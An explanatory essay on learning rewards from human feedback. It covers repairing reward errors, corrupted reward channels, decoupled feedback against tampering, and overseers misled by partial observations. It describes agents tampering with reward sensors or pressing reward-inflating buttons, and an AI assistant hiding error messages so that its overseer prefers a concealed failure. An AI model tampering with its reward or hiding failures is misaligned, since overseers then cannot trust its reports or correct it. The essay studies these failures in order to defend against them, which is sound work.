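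The overseer had only compared the behaviour of policies trained for the shorter time. A likely explanation is that longer training led the glucose policy to treatments that no earlier policy had found, where the reward still had errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during repair. This is sensible, but it means the repair is valid only for a certain amount of optimisation. Someone who wants to train for longer can instead continue the repair by comparing the longer-trained policies with the reference policy and refitting the correction.

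### When a question finds the error

PBRR can find a reward error only in a state that the trained policy or the reference policy reaches, so no comparison will show the half-glued chair until the household robot can open the workshop.

Assisted reward design can reach such cases earlier, because the program can propose a house in which the workshop door is already open. It can also propose a house with a fish tank if the collection of environments contains one. The designer doesn't have to think of fish if the collection comes from recordings of many real homes. But the program must still be able to work out what the robot would do in the proposed house. The simulated car planned only ten time steps ahead, so a mistake that appeared only on a longer journey would have stayed hidden.

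He and Dragan's program can also miss errors that only rare environments reveal, because it selects from randomly drawn candidates. It examined 64 candidates per proposal. If one environment in 10,000 reveals an error, the chance that the candidates include such an environment is 0.6% for one proposal and about 5.6% over nine. He and Dragan suggest searching the space of environments directly, which would resemble the search for highest-reward hypothetical queries.

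The designer must also recognise the problem. This is fairly easy when a short clip shows one car almost hitting another. It is harder in the glucose task, where each trajectory lasts 5,760 steps and the overseer compares stretches of up to 1,920. The simulated overseer could add up the true reward over the whole stretch, which a doctor could not do by eye. In the tomato task, PBRR performed worse when the overseer's answers became so noisy that accuracy on a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time fell to 75%.

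Finally, the designer needs a way to express the correction. If the written reward has no feature for living animals, changing its weights won't protect the fish without also affecting other appliances. In He and Dragan's method, the designer can add a feature, and the program then recalculates what all the earlier designs imply. PBRR's neural network can learn such a distinction itself if its inputs distinguish a fish tank from a lamp.

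### The cost of environments and clips

Answering a question about an environment takes the designer more work than comparing two clips. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. In He and Dragan's study, experts had ten minutes just to become familiar with the features, and each answer was a complete set of weights. The designer can reuse earlier weights or write a reward for the new environment alone, which earlier research found easier than writing one that works everywhere.

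A comparison of two trajectories gives at most 1 bit of information if ties aren't allowed, while a choice among five rewards gives at most 2.3 bits. Most of Mindermann and colleagues' experiments used a million candidate rewards. Identifying one of them takes about 20 bits, which requires at least 20 comparisons or nine choices among five, even if every question is perfect and the designer makes no mistakes. Designing a reward from scratch can reveal more than either, because the designer implicitly rejects many alternatives at once. Mindermann and colleagues also expect good questions to be easier to find when they are about rewards, because there are far fewer rewards than trajectories, but they left comparing the two kinds of question with real people for later work.

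PBRR's questions are simpler but far more numerous. At five seconds each, the 12,482 pandemic comparisons would take about 17 hours. Comparing two whole courses of a pandemic would probably take much longer, and at a minute each the total would be 208 hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the answers partly because collecting so many from experts would be too expensive. The comparisons in each round came from only 158 trajectories, 79 from each policy, so an expert might save time by ranking or scoring the trajectories instead, though the experiments didn't test this.

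PBRR trains only one policy per round, whereas to choose a single environment, He and Dragan's program solved about 32,000 planning problems, one for each combination of 64 environments and 500 plausible rewards. This took four minutes because their simulator could plan for hundreds of cars at once. Planning for one car at a time would have taken about three and a half hours. If each plan required training a policy by reinforcement learning for an hour, one question would take about 32,000 hours. Questions about environments are therefore practical mainly where planning is fast, as in the driving task, and comparisons of clips are more practical where each new policy takes a long time to train.

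## When the right question gets a misleading answer

Suppose the designers find the fish tank in time. They show the overseer a ten-second clip in which the household robot switches off the pump at midnight. The fish are still swimming when the clip ends, so the overseer approves. The overseer has now judged this kind of state, which closes the coverage gap, but the reward model will still reward the robot for switching off the pump, and the fish will die. A hundred more clips of the same length wouldn't fix the error, because the overseer would approve those too.

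Several theorems describe when a learner can recover the true reward from answers that may be wrong. Much depends on whether the learner can get a second judgement that doesn't share the first one's mistake.

### A reward that may be wrong in some states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add a corruption function $C$ to the usual description of reinforcement learning. In state $s$ the true reward is $\dot R(s)$, but the agent observes

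$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The paper models this error as a function that turns the true reward in each state into the observed one, and the same kind of function can describe a software bug or a deceived supervisor. The shower gives the same false reading every time, so the error doesn't average out over many visits as random noise would.

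"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem for this setting. If any true reward and any corruption function are possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could suffer. For example, suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. In one possible world, both readings are correct. In another, the true rewards are the other way round. The robot's observations are the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a share $p$ of its time in the shower and the rest baking, it loses an average of $1-p$ per step in the first world and $p$ in the second. Its worst-case loss is therefore at least 0.5 per step, which is half the largest possible loss of 1.

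The general proof pairs every world with another in which each true reward $\dot R(s)$ becomes $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The more true reward a policy earns in one world, the less it earns in the other. More exploration doesn't help the agent tell the two worlds apart, because each state gives the same observed reward in both.

Everitt and colleagues say the result is not surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. They therefore also assume that the robot can reach every state and stay there, that high rewards are common, and that only a few states are corrupt. Even then, they construct cases with two potentially corrupt states in which an agent that maximises observed reward loses nearly all the reward it could have earned. An agent that treats observed reward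 only as evidence about true reward does just as badly, for almost any prior beliefs. After visiting every state, it settles on one, but the same observations fit a world in which that state has the lowest true reward and another has the highest. With 100 potentially corrupt states, the loss in that world is 0.99 per step.

### Judging the shower from the kitchen

The robot in these examples learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call a state like the shower self-observing. Their remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another.

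Suppose the robot can be in the kitchen, the hall or the shower, with true rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. In each place it can receive ratings of all three, but the shower garbles whatever it receives there:

| Where the robot receives the ratings | Rating of the kitchen | Rating of the hall | Rating of the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

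In each place, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives a rating of that place only, which is 0.6 in the kitchen, 0.3 in the hall and 1 in the shower. It will stay in the shower, and nothing it observes will contradict the rating of 1.

The full table is enough to determine the true rewards if the designers know that at most one place garbles ratings. If the shower were really worth 1, the ratings received in both the kitchen and the hall would be wrong, so two places would be garbling ratings. The shower must therefore be worth 0. The majority rating in each column is the true reward. If the robot had only the kitchen and the shower, it would have two conflicting ratings of the shower and could not tell which was right, unless the designers knew that the kitchen was safe.

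Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward when it can judge it from more than $2q$ states, or from one state known to be safe. Without a known safe state, the agent needs three states to judge from if one may be corrupt, and five if two may be. The proof shows that the expected learning time is finite, but its bound on that time grows exponentially with the number of steps needed to get from one state to another.

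Hypothetical queries fit this rule well, because a person in the kitchen can tell the robot what standing in the shower is worth before it goes there. Retrospective queries, in which the overseer judges a state after the robot has left it, can also satisfy the rule. Everitt and colleagues suggest collecting a supervisor's evaluations when the agent is back in the lab. But returning the robot to the lab doesn't correct bad evidence, such as a recording made in the shower while steam fogged its camera.

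*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to single actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Suppose cleaning deserves a rating of 1 and pressing a certain button deserves −1, but pressing it adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. An ordinary agent receives a rating of 9 for pressing and 1 for cleaning, so it learns to press. If the decoupled agent presses half the time, the button adds an average of 5 to the ratings of both actions. Cleaning then averages 6 and pressing 4, so the agent learns to clean.

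*REALab* (2020) introduced a 3D environment for studying tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper in it, while the decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. The method's guarantee holds only if the corruption adds the same amount to the rating no matter which action the question is about, so a button that raised only the ratings of button-pressing would defeat it.

### When every answer repeats the mistake

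The majority rule assumes that errors depend on where the robot is when it gets an answer, not on what the answer is about. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption natural for faulty sensors but say that human misjudgements probably need different ones. An overseer who believes that fish can live without a pump will give the same wrong answer in the kitchen, the hall and the lab. The whole column of the table would then be wrong, and so would the majority answer. A second judgement based on better information, such as a look at the tank the next morning, would be more useful here.

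In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study overseers who see only part of what happened. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. When the overseer sees no error, they don't know whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation.

Suppose leaving the computer alone is worth 0 and a failed installation is worth −5, whether or not the assistant hides the error. An overseer who sees a quiet log thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing happened and a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so they value the log at −0.5, which is 4.5 more than a visible failure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they will prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 98.9% of the time. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of this preference more precise. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always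 produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy that looks best to the overseer, which may not be the best policy.

A developer who knows what the overseer believed can sometimes undo the error. Suppose the overseer has also judged logs that clearly show nothing was run, which fixes that value at 0. If $h$ is the value of a hidden failure, then

$$0.9\times 0+0.1\times h=-0.5$$

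and $h$ is −5, as it should be. But if the developer wrongly assumes beliefs of 80% and 20%, the same answer gives −2.5. Without the clear logs, the developer has one equation for two unknown values. Lang and colleagues prove both kinds of result. In some settings the answers determine the true return up to a constant, and in others they leave an ambiguity that no amount of data removes, even when the developer knows the overseer's beliefs exactly.

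### Ratings that keep the right order on average

Wrong answers can do lasting damage even when the overseer ranks everything correctly on average. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, study an overseer who gives each action a score. The average score always rises with the true reward, but personal bias can stretch or squeeze the scale, and the random part of a score can be irregular. In their main example, an action with true reward $r$ between 0 and 1 receives the rating

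$$r^2+r^2\,\epsilon\,|\epsilon|$$

where $\epsilon$ is normally distributed noise. The average rating is $r^2$, which preserves the order.

The learner has a fixed set of ratings and uses pessimism, which means it subtracts a penalty from each action's average rating. The penalty is larger for actions with fewer ratings. The data cover the best action well, which is normally enough for a pessimistic learner to succeed. But Ji and colleagues construct cases in which the expected loss stays above a fixed share of the highest possible reward, however large the dataset.

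A poor action with only a few ratings can end up ranked above the best one if those ratings are too high by more than the penalty. The learner sets the penalty from the variance of the noise, but variance doesn't determine how often extreme ratings occur. Normally distributed noise exceeds four standard deviations upwards about once in 32,000 draws, while $\epsilon|\epsilon|$ noise does so about once in 240. Suppose there are 1,000 poor actions with one rating each, and the penalty is four standard deviations. The chance that at least one rating is too high by more than the penalty is about 3% with normal noise and 99% with $\epsilon|\epsilon|$ noise.

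This failure therefore still involves coverage. Collecting more data in the same proportions may leave the poor actions with as few ratings as before, but rating those actions again would show which high scores were luck. Ji and colleagues also prove that the loss falls to zero if the learner knows the shape of the noise and sets its penalty to match, although they consider this unrealistic with human ratings.

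The bias in the scale has a milder effect, which remains even when every action has the same number of ratings. True rewards of 0 and 0.1 become average ratings of 0 and 0.01, so the learner needs many more ratings to tell them apart. In the example, the loss after $n$ ratings can shrink as slowly as $1/n^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many ratings.

Zhu and colleagues' error bound for comparisons shrinks faster, as $1/\sqrt n$, but it assumes that people's comparisons follow the true reward. When Ji and colleagues applied the same bias to comparisons, the advantage disappeared. In a choice between two actions with average ratings between 0 and 1, ratings with ordinary noise of variance up to 4 always needed fewer answers than comparisons. Ji and colleagues argue that comparisons work better in practice because people compare with less bias than they rate. That is plausible, but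 it is a claim about people that the theorem can't establish.

### Misleading answers in a small, unmarked set

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) considers feedback that is biased in a small share $\alpha$ of contexts, with nothing to mark which ones. Contexts arrive at random. The learner sees each one and uses everything it has learned so far to decide whether to ask for a comparison. It can't request a particular kind of context, so it is weaker than ReQueST, which can compose its own cases.

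The analysis compares two possible worlds whose rewards differ only in the biased contexts. The strength of the bias is $\varepsilon$, so a label there favours one action with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. Elsewhere, labels are coin flips. If choosing the policy for the wrong world costs $\gamma$, then after $n$ contexts the worst-case loss is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa},\qquad \kappa=4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

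If 1% of contexts are biased and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the bound is about 11% of $\gamma$ after 1,000 contexts and under 0.01% after 10,000. Reducing the loss to 1% of $\gamma$ takes at least 4,000 contexts.

Gaikwad then gives the learner an oracle that marks the biased contexts. The learner can now ask only about those, and about 230 questions are enough for the same target. But it still has to wait for marked contexts to arrive, and seeing 230 of them takes about 23,000 contexts on average. Both bounds depend on $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ in nearly the same way, so the oracle mainly saves the overseer's time. The theorem doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that a learner without the oracle needs exponentially many samples, because the theorem's lower bound on the loss falls exponentially as samples accumulate.

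The setup's definition also doesn't match its proof. According to the definition, labels in the biased contexts favour the truly better action 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other. But if A is better in the first world, B is better in the second, where labels favour B 40% of the time and therefore A 60%. The two worlds then produce identical labels, and no number of questions can separate them. The proof instead uses labels that favour A 60% of the time in the first world and 40% in the second. That describes an overseer who is right 60% of the time in both worlds, so the feedback is noisy but not misleading.

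If the definition is taken literally, marking the biased contexts doesn't solve the problem either. The learner could identify where the labels may be wrong, but not whether to follow or reverse them. Marking still helps if developers send those cases to a better-informed overseer. The paper is a single-author working draft, which its author describes as open to revision and critique, and the version of 15 September 2025 has placeholders in place of its experimental figures. The paper is best read as a proposal that needs correcting, and it doesn't show that asking enough well-placed questions overcomes misleading feedback.

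### Which errors more questions can correct

Asking more questions corrects random errors, but sometimes it takes thousands. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that the answer to a comparison can be very unpredictable and still carry almost no information about what the overseer would conclude after careful thought. If a distracted overseer picks the better clip 51% of the time, each answer gives about 0.0003 bits, and the learner needs at least about 3,500 answers to get one bit. The paper's lower bounds apply to every procedure, including those that choose each question based on earlier answers.

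Systematic errors are different. Suppose an overseer overrates a state by 2 points on average, and individual ratings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5. After $n$ ratings, the typical error of their mean is

$$\sqrt{2^2+\frac{5^2}{n}}$$

which is 2.06 points after 100 ratings and 2.0006 after 10,000. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a standard policy-learning algorithm. Averaging over more trajectories reduces the noise in each update, but the updates still push the policy towards behaviour that the biased reward favours.

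The answers themselves may not reveal which kind of error they contain. In an example from *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), an expert appears to take the best action in 80% of recorded demonstrations. The expert may always take it while 20% of the records are corrupt, or the records may be accurate and the expert may sometimes act differently. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity for users, since a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one. It notes that researchers often treat systematic bias as a data-quality flaw that better auditing and collection can fix.

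A held-back test doesn't detect the problem, because its answers come from the same overseer and contain the same mistakes. Developers can instead repeat some of the old questions under better conditions. They could show the overseer the tank the next morning, provide the complete installation log, or ask somebody who keeps fish. If the better-informed answers agree with the originals, the money is probably better spent on states that nobody has asked about. If they differ in a consistent direction, the developers should change how they ask questions before collecting more answers.

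### Are typical overseers this bad?

One objection to worst-case theorems is that they have little to do with ordinary people, who don't make mistakes in the pattern that would mislead a robot most. The objection has some force, because real corruption is not arbitrary, and reward models trained on ordinary people's answers have produced useful summarisers and chatbots. Ji and colleagues make a similarly optimistic assumption in their model, that bias doesn't stop a person from recognising the best option on average.

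But an ordinary overseer can make the mistake about the hidden error message. The overseer in that model forms beliefs from what they see and compares clips based on those beliefs, which Lang and colleagues call an optimistic assumption about real people. The users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release also gave misleading approval, though they were not adversaries.

Training can also turn a rare mistake into a common one, because it steers the agent towards whatever the overseer overrates. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose a quantilising agent, which optimises less strictly by picking at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold. With 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, and rewards between 0 and 1, their threshold is about 0.97. If at least 32 states qualify, the agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time, and its loss is at most about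 0.06 per step, provided it can stay in the state it picks.

The protection weakens as one mistake affects more states. An overseer who is wrong about a single tank misjudges few states, but one who is wrong about everything that should stay on overnight may misjudge many. If 300 of the 1,000 states are corrupt, the same bound allows a loss of 0.80.
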